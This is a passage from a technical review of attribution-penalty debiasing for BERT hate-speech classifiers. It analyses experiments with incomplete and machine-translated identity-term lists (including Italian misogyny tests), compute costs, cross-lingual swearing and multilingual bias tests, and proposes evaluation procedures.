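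After debiasing, auditors can still find biased predictions if they choose the right attribution method. Before debiasing, occlusion and attention worked equally well on BERT, each with a correlation of 0.62 between the attribution of identity terms and individual unfairness. Occlusion and several gradient-based methods stayed reliable after debiasing, but attention did not, so the objection holds for only some attribution methods.

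Wang and colleagues give two reasons why their findings differ from those of Dimanov and colleagues. Dimanov and colleagues chose the penalty strength by accuracy alone, which can favour a model that remains biased. They also measured only the size of the attributions, not whether higher attributions went with more biased predictions.

This reply covers only biases that a swap test can detect. When researchers replace "Muslim" with "Christian", an unlisted word such as "mosque" may stay in the comment. A model that infers the group from "mosque" could give both versions the same high score. Its individual unfairness and the attribution of "Muslim" would both be low, but it would still flag harmless comments about Muslims.

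People can also misjudge attributions. In a small study, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate how biased 48 predictions looked, based on different kinds of attribution. Ratings based on the L2 form of input × gradient had a correlation of only 0.12 with individual unfairness, although annotators found this method the easiest to interpret. The correlation was 0.43 for a version of occlusion that ignores whether a word raises or lowers the score.

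### Computing time

SOC makes training much slower because it needs extra classifier runs. Kennedy and colleagues timed one pass through the Gab training data. Attanasio and colleagues timed ten complete runs of training and evaluation and averaged the totals over three other datasets. They also timed their own method, entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), which needs no list of identity terms and trains BERT to spread its attention over more of the sentence.

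| Method | One pass through the Gab data | Ten complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated BERT | 5 min 1 s | 7 hours |
| Plain occlusion penalty | 12 min 36 s | not tested |
| SOC penalty | 19 min 38 s | 72 hours |
| EAR | not tested | 22 hours |

SOC took about four times as long as unmitigated BERT in the first comparison and ten times as long in the second. The two ratios probably differ because of the data and training settings. Purohit and colleagues found that SOC took only 1.6 times as long per pass on an older graphics processor. SOC also used only about 7% more memory in the original experiments.

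EAR's 22 hours of training make it look slower than it is, because Attanasio and colleagues trained it for 20 full passes through the data but stopped training unmitigated BERT once its results no longer improved. They say the EAR calculation itself adds little time.

One SOC run took about seven hours on average, which is practical for most organisations. Comparing five penalty strengths (values of α) with ten runs each would take about 360 hours, or 15 days, on a single processor.

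Repeated runs are especially important for SOC. Attanasio and colleagues found that its results on English tweets about women had a standard deviation of 37% across runs, compared with 13% for EAR. On Gab and Stormfront, however, the SOC penalty had made F1 more consistent than with unmitigated BERT.

Other attribution methods are much faster. Wang and colleagues measured 0.025 seconds per comment for input × gradient on BERT, compared with 0.33 seconds for ordinary occlusion, which masks every word in turn. These times are for explaining a finished model's predictions, and training with a penalty takes more computation. Once trained, the debiased classifier runs as fast as any other BERT model because it no longer calculates attributions.

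## What happens when terms are missing from the list

Kennedy and colleagues drew their list from Gab posts, but it still missed some of the words that cause bias on Gab. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on the same collection of posts and found 20 words that contributed heavily to false positives but were not on the list. Some are insults, such as "nazi", but others are ordinary identity terms, including "immigrant", "migrants", "liberal" and "african". *SS-BERT* (2021) reports errors on comments containing "liberal", "irish", "asian" or "chinese", none of which were on its term list.

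These findings show that gaps are common, but not how they affect a classifier trained with an attribution penalty. To measure the effect, researchers have to train with an incomplete list and test the words left out. Attanasio and colleagues did this and saw a large drop in performance, while Wang and colleagues penalised only five words and saw almost no drop.

### Removing "woman" and "women"

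Attanasio and colleagues trained their models on 4,000 English tweets from a dataset for detecting misogyny, 45% of them hateful, and measured accuracy on another 1,000. To measure bias, they used the template test from Nozza and colleagues, which uses 12 words for women. They trained each model ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

They first used the SOC penalty with the full list from Kennedy and colleagues, then removed "woman" and "women", the only two words also on the test list. Most of the other 23 words are about religion, race or sexuality, and only "lesbian" refers specifically to women.

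| Score (%) | Unmitigated BERT | SOC, full list | SOC, two words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC, templates | 70.97 | 78.11 | 68.58 |
| BPSN AUC, templates | 66.62 | 76.60 | 67.38 |
| F1 for hateful texts, templates | 64.61 | 58.89 | 41.38 |
| Weighted F1, templates | 58.19 | 51.88 | 38.49 |
| F1 for hateful texts, real tweets | 70.21 | 60.47 | 43.65 |
| Weighted F1, real tweets | 69.60 | 57.39 | 51.14 |

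Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, weighted by the number of each.

Attanasio and colleagues conclude that methods based on term lists have a serious weakness, but the AUC scores support only the narrower conclusion that removing the two words from the list eliminated nearly all of the benefit of debiasing. The removal didn't clearly make the model more biased than unmitigated BERT, because subgroup AUC was 2.4 points lower but BPSN AUC was 0.8 points higher.

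Even the full list left out ten of the 12 test words, yet it raised average subgroup AUC by 7.1 points. If only "woman" and "women" had improved, from the average of 71% to a perfect 100%, the average over all 12 words would have risen by only 4.8 points. To produce the whole gain by themselves, both words would have had to start at 57% or lower. Unlisted words such as "girl" and "wife" therefore probably benefited too, although chance may account for part of the gain.

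In one published example, however, the SOC model with the full list flagged a cheerful tweet addressed to a "girl", which unmitigated BERT had classified correctly. This could happen if the penalty on "woman" had made the model rely more on "girl". But Attanasio and colleagues chose the example to illustrate errors that their own method avoided, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Why accuracy fell so far

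Even with the full list, the penalty lowered F1 on real tweets by almost ten points, though it barely changed F1 on Gab. On the templates, the full list improved AUC, which measures how well the scores rank the sentences, but lowered F1. This is possible because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The scores may have been in a better order while too many of them were on the wrong side of the threshold. If so, a different threshold would have recovered some of the lost F1.

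The further drop from 60.47% to 43.65% is harder to explain. The remaining 23 words are probably rare in tweets collected to study misogyny, so the model should have behaved much like unmitigated BERT and scored close to 70%. Instead it did worse than a model that flags every tweet, which would score 63%.

Failed training runs are one possible cause. Suppose seven of the ten runs did as well as runs with the full list and the other three flagged nothing. On real tweets, F1 for hateful texts would average 42.3% and weighted F1 would average 51.5%, both close to the published figures. On the templates, the same assumption predicts the F1 for hateful texts almost exactly, but it gives a weighted F1 of 46% instead of the published 38%, so it can't be the whole explanation. The results of the individual runs would show whether some runs failed, but the paper has only averages.

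The standard deviation between runs was 37% for SOC and 13% for EAR, but Attanasio and colleagues don't say which score this refers to or whether it is relative to the average. If it is relative and applies to every score, two ten-run averages for SOC would typically differ by chance by about 13 points for subgroup AUC and 10 points for F1. Removing the two words from the list lowered subgroup AUC by 9.5 points and F1 by 16.8, so neither drop is clearly more than chance. The paper's significance tests compare EAR with the other models, not the full list with the shortened one.

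Attanasio and colleagues also chose their own training settings for unmitigated BERT but kept the original ones for SOC, so some of the difference in accuracy may not come from the penalty. They could have checked this by running the SOC code with the penalty switched off. *Dissecting Deep Language Models* (Attanasio, 2022), a doctoral thesis, repeats the same averages, so it doesn't count as a second experiment.

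### A list that fits the test poorly

Attanasio and colleagues also tested the full list on MLMA, a set of tweets that attack many kinds of groups. They trained on 5,082 English tweets and measured bias with the template test from Dixon and colleagues. The list covers only nine of the test's 50 terms.

| Score (%) | Unmitigated BERT | SOC | A model that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC, templates | 69.38 | 56.15 | not applicable |
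| BPSN AUC, templates | 67.12 | 55.58 | not applicable |
| F1 for hateful texts, templates | 39.65 | 59.89 | 66.7 |
| Weighted F1, templates | 50.24 | 33.79 | 33.3 |
| F1 for hateful texts, real tweets | 70.14 | 86.24 | 93.6 |

Here the SOC model was much worse than unmitigated BERT at ranking the template sentences, and only slightly better than chance. Its higher F1 on real tweets is misleading, because 88% of the test tweets are hateful and a model can score well by flagging nearly all of them. The template results suggest it did something like this, since its weighted F1 nearly matches that of a model that flags everything.

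The weighting of the training examples may be as much to blame as the poor match between the list and the test. For unmitigated BERT, Attanasio and colleagues adjusted the weights so that the rare harmless tweets counted as much in total as the hateful ones. For SOC, they kept the original settings. If these included the tenfold weight on hateful posts that Kennedy and colleagues had used on Gab, harmless tweets made up only about 1.3% of the total weight, so training did little to teach the model to recognize them.

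Scores for each term would help distinguish the two explanations. If only the 41 unlisted terms did badly, the list would be the likely cause, but if all nine listed terms did badly too, the likely cause would be the weighting. A run with a better list and the same settings would be an even clearer test. Attanasio and colleagues report neither term-level scores nor such a run.

### Penalising only five pronouns

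Wang and colleagues also tested an incomplete list, because developers can rarely list every word that refers to a group. They trained models on comments about women or men and penalised only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her". They then measured bias using their full vocabulary of 222 words per gender. The five pronouns are about 1% of that vocabulary.

The short list reduced bias slightly less than the full vocabulary did, but it preserved accuracy better. Wang and colleagues describe the overall effect of the missing words as minimal. They give these results only as a chart, so the exact size of the loss isn't clear. They also found that the five pronouns worked almost as well as the full vocabulary for using attributions to detect biased predictions.

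This is encouraging for anyone who has to write a list, but the experiment covers only gender, where the words fall into two familiar groups and a few pronouns are very common. No English pronoun identifies someone as Muslim or disabled. Both genders also had some words on the list, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a group with none.

### Why the results conflict

The two experiments differ in so many ways that their results may not conflict at all:

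| | Attanasio and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the incomplete list | 23, almost all for other groups | 5 pronouns, covering both genders |
| Test texts | Templates with 12 words for women | Real comments with 222 words per gender |
| Measures of bias | AUC scores | Gaps between women and men, individual unfairness |
| Attribution method | SOC | Several others, such as attention and gradients |
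| Penalty strength (α) | Kept from the original SOC experiments | Tuned for each measure of bias |
| Training texts | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Runs per model | 10 | 3 |

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences.

Attanasio and colleagues removed every general word for women from the list, while Wang and colleagues kept at least two words for each gender. A few listed words may be enough to help the rest of a group if the penalty spreads to similar words. The full list's result on the misogyny tweets fits this explanation, since two listed words seem to have helped some of the other ten.

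Cai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They penalised 32 words picked out by their own method. "Homosexual" and "transgender" were not among them, but the attributions of both still fell by more than half. To examine this effect, they penalised only six words: "muslims", "islam", "jews", "communist", "racist" and "homo". During training, the attributions of "muslim", "islamic" and "jewish" closely tracked those of the penalised words. The link was weaker for "black" and "homosexuality", which are less similar to the six, and for "race", which is not similar to any of them.

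Cai and colleagues don't compare these changes in attribution with those in a model trained without the penalty, and the attributions of many words can change together as a model learns. A lower attribution also doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. But the pattern is what we would expect if the penalty spreads to similar words, and that spread would explain why "girl" and "wife" lost their protection when "woman" and "women" were removed from the list.

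Listing pronouns can partly make up for related words missing from the list. "She" and "her" are among the most common words in English, so a penalty on them applies to a large share of the comments about women, often ones that also contain rarer words. In "My wife says she is tired", the penalty applies to "she" even though "wife" isn't on the list. A swap test changes both words, giving "My husband says he is tired". If the model no longer reacts to the pronoun, the two predictions will be closer together even if it still reacts to "wife".

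Most identity terms are rare. In the datasets used for *SS-BERT*, words from its list appeared in 21.2% of the Stormfront sentences but only 4.2% of the comments in the larger Twitter dataset. A penalty on those words would have had no direct effect on the other 96% or so of the Twitter comments.

The gaps that Wang and colleagues measured don't show whether a model flags too many harmless comments about both genders. Unmitigated BERT also had little gender bias to remove on two of their four measures. Its individual unfairness was 0.66 points for gender, compared with 3.17 for race, and its gap in false positive rates was 0.03 points, so an incomplete list could hardly have done worse than the full vocabulary on these measures. There was more room for a difference in the gap in false negative rates, which was 12 points.

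The misogyny templates contain no words for men and test only whether a model can tell hateful sentences about women from harmless ones. Each sentence usually has only one identity term, so if that term is missing from the list, there is no pronoun nearby to stand in for it.

Wang and colleagues tuned α to balance accuracy and fairness. They could raise it if a short list made the penalty less effective, or lower it if the penalty hurt accuracy. Attanasio and colleagues kept the original SOC settings, so their results would show the full effect of any setting that suited the new data poorly.

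Tuning may also have made the pronoun list look better than it would in practice. Wang and colleagues measured fairness with all 222 words per gender. If they also used that vocabulary to choose α, they tuned it using words missing from the list, which a developer who doesn't know the missing words couldn't do.

The difference between a missing word and a missing group probably best explains the AUC results, because the experiments by Cai and colleagues independently support it. It doesn't explain why F1 fell so far on the misogyny tweets. Unsuitable settings or failed runs are more likely to have caused that drop.

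### Finding gaps by leaving terms out

Developers can test how much their own model depends on each part of its list by removing words on purpose and retraining. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* includes a similar check for other debiasing methods. Its test used identity terms held out of training, because a method may make a model fair only for the terms it was trained on. For an attribution penalty, the procedure could look like this:

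1. Prepare a test that gives a separate score for every identity term, including terms that have never been on the list. Use both templates and real harmless text, and keep a set of labelled posts from the site to measure accuracy.

2. Train unmitigated BERT and a model with the full list, using the same code, settings and seeds for both. The only difference should be the penalty. Five seeds are a reasonable start.

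3. Train a control model with a penalty on random words that are about as common as the listed ones. Herrewijnen (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, found that guiding a model's attention with random words often helped as much as using words chosen by people. The chosen words did better at making models less sensitive to strong misleading cues, which is the kind of problem that identity terms cause. If the random list works as well as the real one, the benefit doesn't come from the choice of terms.

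4. Remove one term, retrain with every seed and look at that term's score. Start with the most common term for each group. For example, remove "muslim" but keep "muslims", "islam" and "islamic".

5. Put the term back, then remove all the terms for one group and retrain again. Check the scores for that group and for every other group, since the model may start to rely on different words.

6. Compare the models seed by seed, and publish the result of every run. Count the runs that flag almost everything or almost nothing, because a few of these can dominate an average.

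A simple way to summarise the results is to calculate how much of the improvement survives the removal:

retained benefit = (score with the gap − score without a penalty) / (score with the full list − score without a penalty)

Retained benefit is 1 if the missing words made no difference, 0 if the model is no better than unmitigated BERT, and negative if it is worse. For the misogyny templates, it is 0.76 / 9.98, or 8%, for BPSN AUC and −2.39 / 7.14, or −33%, for subgroup AUC. The ratio is useful only if the full list clearly improved the score. Otherwise the denominator is close to zero, and small chance differences produce huge values.

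The number of seeds determines how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose the difference between two models varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 5 points. With five seeds, the average difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be due to chance. With 20 seeds, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the same drop would be fairly convincing.

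The main obstacle to testing the effect of missing terms is computing time. Each SOC run takes about seven hours, so removing each of 25 terms in turn with five seeds would take 875 hours, or more than five weeks on one processor. A smaller experiment with five seeds could run two tests for each of six groups, one removing a common term and the other removing all the group's terms, but would still take 420 hours. A faster attribution method would reduce the time, but the results might not apply to a model trained with SOC.

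Keeping α fixed shows the effect of the missing terms alone, while tuning it again for each list is closer to what a developer would do. If α is tuned again, the validation data for measuring bias shouldn't include the removed terms, because the developer would then be using knowledge of the gap to correct for it.

If removing a single term does little harm but removing all the terms for a group does, it is probably more important to include a few common words for every group than every possible word for some. If removing a single term is enough to bring back its bias, the similar words still on the list aren't preventing that bias, and the list should include every form of each term.

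Adding words to the list may worsen a classifier's performance. Cai and colleagues recommend short lists because the penalty also affects similar words that may not need it. In their experiments on Gab, training with the 25-word list from Kennedy and colleagues lowered F1 from 48.59 to 44.88. The list's length may not explain the drop, since Cai and colleagues' own list was longer and lowered F1 by less than a point. However, they applied the penalty for only a third of the training.

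Leaving terms out can't reveal a group that nobody thought of. To find one, developers can run the finished model on a large amount of harmless text and calculate, for each word, the share of texts containing it that the model flags. Words with a high share are candidates for the list. Cai and colleagues used a similar measure on their training posts, but it missed "homosexual" and "transgender" because the model was mostly correct when it relied on these words in those posts. Using harmless text from another source avoids this problem.

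A high share doesn't prove that a word causes the false positives, since it may tend to appear alongside one that does. Developers should check each candidate's attribution, then add the word to the list, retrain and see whether the false positives disappear.

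## What happens when the list is translated

Most published term lists are in English, so a developer working in another language may translate one. In Todesco's article, Nozza warns that automatic translators haven't done this well enough and that people have to do some of the work. Attanasio and colleagues tried a translated list on Italian tweets, in the same paper as their experiment on missing terms.

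### The Italian experiment

The researchers translated the English list from Kennedy and colleagues with Google Translate. They kept both forms where Italian has a masculine and a feminine, so "muslim" became "musulmano" and "musulmana". They then fine-tuned an Italian version of BERT on 5,000 tweets, with and without an SOC penalty on the translated words, and ran each model ten times.

The tweets and the template test come from a misogyny-detection competition described in *AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020). The test has 1,908 sentences, half of them misogynous, with frames such as "apprezziamo" ("we appreciate") or "picchiamo" ("we beat") followed by a word for women. The 18 words are the singular and plural forms of nine nouns: "donna" (woman), "femmina" (female), "mamma" (mum), "nonna" (grandmother), "fidanzata" (fiancée or girlfriend), "morosa" (girlfriend), "compagna"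 (partner), "casalinga" (housewife) and "matrona" (matron).

| Score (%) | Unmitigated BERT | SOC, translated list | EAR (no list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC, templates | 47.30 | 45.54 | 48.59 |
| BPSN AUC, templates | 47.54 | 45.88 | 48.65 |
| F1 for hateful texts, templates | 61.17 | 51.62 | 62.71 |
| Weighted F1, templates | 39.72 | 46.34 | 40.64 |
| F1 for hateful texts, real tweets | 83.56 | 81.73 | 84.68 |
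| Weighted F1, real tweets | 81.57 | 80.28 | 83.29 |

Attanasio and colleagues conclude that simply translating a list is not an option, but their results only weakly support this. All the AUC scores are slightly below 50%, so none of the three models ranked the template sentences better than chance, and a gap of two or three points between them is little evidence of which is less biased. On real Italian tweets, the penalty lowered F1 for hateful texts by only 1.8 points, whereas the original English list had lowered it by almost ten points on English tweets. The translated words may be rare in the Italian tweets, in which case the penalty seldom applied.

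The penalty based on the translated list raised weighted F1 on the templates, but the models with and without it both classified about 47% of the sentences correctly, a little worse than a coin toss. This figure and the flagging rates below are rough estimates from the two F1 scores, treating the averages as if they came from a single run. Unmitigated BERT flagged about 83% of the misogynous sentences and 88% of the harmless ones. With the penalty, the model flagged about 57% and 63%. Flagging fewer sentences of both kinds raises weighted F1 when a model has been flagging nearly everything.

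The experiment also had no list written by Italian speakers, so its results can't show how much of any loss came from the translation, from SOC and its training settings, or from a poor match between the list and the test.

The translated list suited the test badly. Attanasio and colleagues don't print it, but it probably shares only "donna" and "donne" with the test's 18 terms. That is 11% coverage, compared with 17% in the English experiment. A flawless translation would have had the same coverage, because the English list has no words for grandmothers, housewives or girlfriends.

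### Why the scores are below chance

A subgroup AUC below 50% suggests that the model processed the rest of the sentence incorrectly, because an identity term that adds the same amount to every score in its subgroup doesn't change the order of those scores.

Attanasio and colleagues list the ten words that unmitigated BERT had overfitted most in the Italian tweets. The list includes sexual insults, but also "bel", "bella" and "bellissima" (forms of "beautiful"), probably because many of the misogynous tweets are sexual comments about women's looks. Compliments count as harmless in the template test. Fersini and colleagues cite "nonne belle" ("beautiful grandmothers") as a sentence that the competing systems often misclassified, and about 39% of predictions for "nonna" were wrong. The systems also misclassified about 48% of the sentences with the rare verbs "malmenare" (to beat up) and "seviziare"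 (to torture).

A model trained on these tweets can therefore rate a compliment as more toxic than a threat. A penalty on identity terms doesn't directly address this problem, regardless of who wrote the list.

Jigsaw's entry in the competition did much better once it had suitable training data. Lees, Sorensen and Kivlichan (2020), in *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2*, report a score of 0.649 for a system trained on the tweets alone. The score gives equal weight to AUC on real tweets and the bias scores on the templates. A second system, also trained on the organisers' 2,014 template sentences for training and about 11,000 Wikipedia sentences containing the test's own identity terms, scored 0.883. The test was generous to the second system, which was trained on very similar sentences, but the result does show that a model can learn to rank them.

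Term frequencies in the Wikipedia sample also give context for the 11% coverage. "Donna" and "donne" account for about 7,400 of the sentences, or 66%, while "matrona" accounts for eight and "morosa" for six.

One of Jigsaw's ten models had a subgroup AUC of about 0.5 or less for every word, while most of the others were above 0.9 for nearly every word. One such failure lowers a ten-run average by almost five points, which is more than the gap between the translated list and unmitigated BERT, which was less than two points.

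### How translation changes a list

English adjectives have one form, so "mexican" matches both "Mexican worker" and "Mexican women". Italian adjectives change with gender and number, so "mexican" becomes "messicano", "messicana", "messicani" or "messicane". Kennedy's list has "mexican" but not "mexicans", so a translation that kept both genders of each entry would still lack both plurals and miss "donne messicane" ("Mexican women").

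The number of forms varies from term to term. In *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) needed four Spanish words for "deaf" ("sordo", "sorda", "sordos", "sordas") but only one phrase for "hard-of-hearing" ("con sordera"). German nouns also change with their role in the sentence. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multilingual HateCheck* that a Jewish man is "der Jude" as the subject and "den Juden" as the direct object.

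Grammatical gender doesn't always match the person's gender. The Spanish and Italian word "persona" is feminine, so even a Muslim man is "una persona musulmana". A list with only masculine forms would miss the word "musulmana" in that phrase.

Translation software tends to choose one gender. Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, found that NLLB, Meta's open translation model, turned "I'm an alcoholic" into a Spanish sentence about a man and "I'm a homemaker" into one about a woman. On average it favored the masculine. Tan and colleagues compared its translations from English with human ones and found that they matched the masculine versions better than the feminine ones, by 12 points on a 100-point scale. Attanasio and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping both the masculine and feminine forms. A developer who accepts the first suggestion for each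 word could end up with a list missing many of the forms used for women.

**Words with several senses.** A translator who sees only the word "race" can't know whether it means "razza" (a group of people) or "gara" (a contest). "Brown" is likely to become "marrone", which Italians use more for objects than for people. Some correct translations introduce new ambiguity. "Ladies" becomes "signore", which also means "sir", and "Democrat" becomes "democratico", which also means "democratic" in general.

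Nozza, Bianchi and Attanasio (2022) give the example of "finocchi" in *HATE-ITA*. The word can mean fennel or be a slur for gay men. Their classifier gave a sentence about the arrival of "i finocchi" a 96% probability of being hateful, and one about a fennel salad 8%. Like other slurs, the word should stay off the term list.

Each version of BERT has its own vocabulary and splits words differently, so a common masculine form may stay whole while a rarer feminine plural is split into two or three pieces. These pieces can pick up bias of their own. Lees and colleagues traced one false positive to "sfigati" ("losers"), which their model split into "sfiga" and "ti". The whole word occurred once in the training data, in a harmless text, but "sfiga" appeared in three examples, two of them hateful. But they found no link between split words and errors across their data, so splitting is mainly a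 risk for the software that has to find the listed terms.

Gaps in the source list carry over to the translation. The translated list lacks "casalinga" and "matrona" because the English list lacks "housewife" and "matron". "Casalinga" may well appear in abuse, since a housewife is an obvious figure in sexist remarks about where women belong. Starting from a list about women would still leave gaps. A dictionary translation of the 12 words in the English misogyny test includes only three of the 18 Italian test words: "donna", "donne" and "fidanzata". "Mother" becomes "madre", for example, while the Italian test has the more familiar "mamma". Even a good Italian list needs someone to check how people use each word, because a word like "morosa" can be both a regional term for a girlfriend and a description of a woman who is behind on her rent.

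### Swear words that don't carry over

Some developers skip the list and train a classifier on English posts, then use it in another language. In *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Nozza (2021) tested this with multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. The English, Italian and Spanish data covered hate speech against immigrants and against women.

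The transfer worked fairly well for tweets about immigrants. On Italian tweets, an Italian model had a macro-F1 (the plain average of F1 for hateful and harmless texts) of 0.777, and a model trained on English had 0.590. The transfer worked less well for tweets about women, where the scores were 0.808 and 0.449.

Nozza used SOC to find which words caused the models' errors and found that the main cause was swearing. "Porca puttana" literally combines "pig" and "whore", but Italians shout it in frustration. Spanish speakers use "puta" in a similar way. English has no close equivalent, so a model trained without Italian or Spanish tweets treats the words literally and flags them as misogynous.

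| Test tweets with these expressions | Number | Correct, trained on other languages | Correct, trained on the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 294 (29% of the test set) | 3% | 99% |
| Spanish | 627 (78% of the test set) | 58% | 82% |

These expressions are common in the data partly because the people who collected it searched for abusive keywords, so the effect would be smaller in everyday posts.

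A very small amount of Italian data made a large difference. When Nozza added 1% of the Italian training set, about 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data, macro-F1 on tweets about women rose from 0.440 to 0.660. The larger *HATE-ITA* experiments also showed a gain from adding Italian data. One multilingual model had a macro-F1 of 56.45% when trained on about 178,000 English examples, 63.52% when trained on a few thousand Italian ones, and 83.34% when trained on both.

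Attanasio and colleagues cite Nozza's result in support of their own, but the two experiments test different things. Their Italian model was trained on Italian tweets, so it could learn what "porca puttana" means, and only the list came from another language. Nozza's finding matters for term lists mainly because it shows which words to watch for in local data. "Puttana" isn't an identity term, and translating "woman" or "muslim" wouldn't produce it, yet it can cause more false positives than any word on the list.

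### The same language in different countries

A list can also miss identity terms when it isn't translated. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, studied 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, all countries where many people tweet in English. They scored the tweets with Perspective, which gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17. Neither Kennedy's list nor Dixon's includes "Tamilian", a word for a person from the Tamil community.

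Some toxic sentences also scored too low. A sentence with the Hindi insult "madarchod", which Indians also use when writing in English, scored 0.10. The same sentence with the equivalent English insult scored 0.97.

Ghosh and colleagues found such words in two steps, without a ready-made list or labelled tweets:

1. For each country, they looked for words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective had scored as toxic. They then kept those that were more typical of that country's toxic tweets than of the other countries'. This left between 260 words (Jamaica) and 666 (India).

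2. They put each noun or name into 33 template sentences in place of "person", and grouped words that changed the scores in similar ways. This separates words that raise the score themselves from words that merely occur in abusive tweets.

For India, one group contained "muslim", "hindu", "indian", "women" and "feminist". These words raised the toxicity scores of mildly negative sentences most, which suggests bias. A second group, ordinary insults, raised the scores of even friendly sentences close to the maximum. A third group included local slurs that Perspective only partly recognised.

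To check the groups, Ghosh and colleagues asked 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the words in the "muslim" and "feminist" group no more offensive than words that barely affected Perspective's scores, so the high scores were indeed mistakes. Nigerian raters found the corresponding group, which included "feminist" and "africans" but also "junkie" and "maggot", more offensive than words that had less effect on Perspective's scores. An outsider might not have expected this from reading the Nigerian list. The raters don't represent whole countries, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the Indian raters probably overrepresent the middle class and upper castes.

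Finding local terms doesn't by itself remove the bias. One study trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments and tried three simple remedies on 120 words that its method had found. Average BPSN AUC was 0.88 with no remedy, 0.86 after leaving out comments with those words, 0.86 after replacing the words with a blank symbol, and 0.90 after further training on a balanced sample. The 120 words included insults as well as identity terms, so a remedy that treats them all alike was unlikely to do well. The study didn't test an attribution penalty.

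### What multilingual test sets teach about translating terms

Building multilingual bias tests raises many of the same problems, and the methods used suit term lists too. For *Multilingual HateCheck*, native speakers of ten languages wrote 36,582 short test cases, freely adapting English ones and choosing seven groups to suit each language. Women appear in all ten tests, while only the Hindi test covers lower-caste people ("shudra"). *Multilingual HateCheck* omits the English tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the other languages have no direct equivalent.

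Röttger and colleagues used these cases to test a multilingual relative of BERT that they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. The table shows how often it correctly left harmless statements about groups unflagged:

| Language | In the training data? | Neutral statements (%) | Positive statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | yes | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Portuguese | yes | 56.6 | 67.1 |
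| Polish | no | 88.6 | 73.8 |
| Mandarin | no | 80.0 | 75.7 |
| German | no | 67.9 | 59.0 |
| French | no | 67.1 | 56.0 |
| Dutch | no | 67.1 | 51.0 |
| Hindi | no | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| Arabic | no | 44.3 | 47.6 |

In Hindi, the model flagged 60% of statements that praised a group. The Portuguese results show that training data in the right language doesn't guarantee good results. The good Polish figures are partly due to a model that flagged too little in Polish overall. The test cases differ between languages, so small gaps between languages aren't meaningful.

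The group with the worst results also changed with the language. Röttger and colleagues compared the same seven groups in French, Italian and Mandarin. Macro-F1 was lowest for gay people in French (56.4, against 70.9 for women), disabled people in Italian (64.4) and black people in Mandarin (66.7). A developer who built a list around the French errors would have started with the wrong group for the other two languages. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a similar set of tests for Hindi, also found that models were biased towards particular target communities.

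Costa-jussà and colleagues wanted sentences about 118 kinds of people in 50 languages. They had already removed terms that make sense only in the United States, such as "Cuban-American". Professional linguists translated whole sentences, because grammar differs too much between languages to translate the words separately and slot them in. They wrote a separate version for each grammatical gender. The linguists had to look words up in dictionaries or encyclopedias rather than trust their own experience, which may be biased, and to record why they chose one translation over another. Reviewers from other companies checked the results.

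A year later, Tan and colleagues did translate the words separately, which is much cheaper. They labelled every slot and word with its gender, number, and case or level of formality, so that a program could combine only matching forms. Two linguists worked on each language. The senior one anticipated problems and gave instructions before the junior one began translating, instead of just correcting the results. Even so, only about half of the 300,752 English sentences are in the version aligned across all eight languages, partly because some terms had no counterpart in at least one language.

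The labelled approach is more useful for a term list, since the list has to contain every form anyway. Translating whole sentences is a good way to determine which sense a word has.

### A procedure for a new language

The steps for drafting a list in English also apply here, but a new language or country requires some extra steps. Nobody has tested these steps together.

1. **Choose the groups locally.** Ask people who moderate or study abuse in that country which groups it targets. Caste, region, dialect and migration history may matter more than the categories on an American list.

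2. **Collect labelled local posts.** Nozza's result with about 25 tweets suggests that even a small set can help, but measuring bias takes far more. Include ordinary posts as well as those found with abusive keywords, so that the model sees harmless swearing and harmless mentions of groups.

3. **Find candidate terms in that data.** As well as ranking words by attribution, put them into local template sentences, as Ghosh and colleagues did, to see whether the word itself raises the score. A translated English list can add further candidates, but shouldn't be the starting point.

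4. **Have speakers review the candidates.** At least two people, preferably from different regions, should review each word. Besides slurs, they should keep general swear words such as "puttana" off the penalised list.

5. **Write out every form.** For each term, list the genders, numbers and cases that the language uses, along with common spellings in other alphabets. A grammar tool can generate the forms, but a speaker should delete those that nobody uses and flag any that coincide with another word, as "signore" does.

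6. **Check that the test works.** Native speakers should write it independently of the term list. Before comparing any debiasing methods, check that unmitigated BERT ranks the template sentences clearly better than chance. If it doesn't, as in the Italian experiment, the sentences or the training data need work first.

7. **Compare several lists with the same settings.** The table shows a set of models that would separate the explanations left open by the Italian experiment.

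| Model | Term list | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated BERT | none | The starting point |
| SOC code with the penalty switched off | none | Against unmitigated BERT: the effect of SOC's training settings |
| SOC | raw machine translation | Against the penalty switched off: what a translated list achieves |
| SOC | the same terms, corrected and fully inflected by speakers | Against the raw translation: the cost of translation errors |
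| SOC | native list | Against the corrected translation: the cost of gaps in the English list |
| EAR | none | Against the native list: whether the list is worth the effort |

At the speed that Attanasio and colleagues measured, ten runs for each of the three SOC lists would take about nine days on one processor. The human work may take longer, so it makes sense to run the raw translation and EAR while the speakers are still reviewing candidates. If the corrected translation later does as well as the native list, speakers of the next language can inflect and check an existing list, but if the native list is clearly better, they will need to start from local posts again.

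## Extracting terms automatically or training without a list

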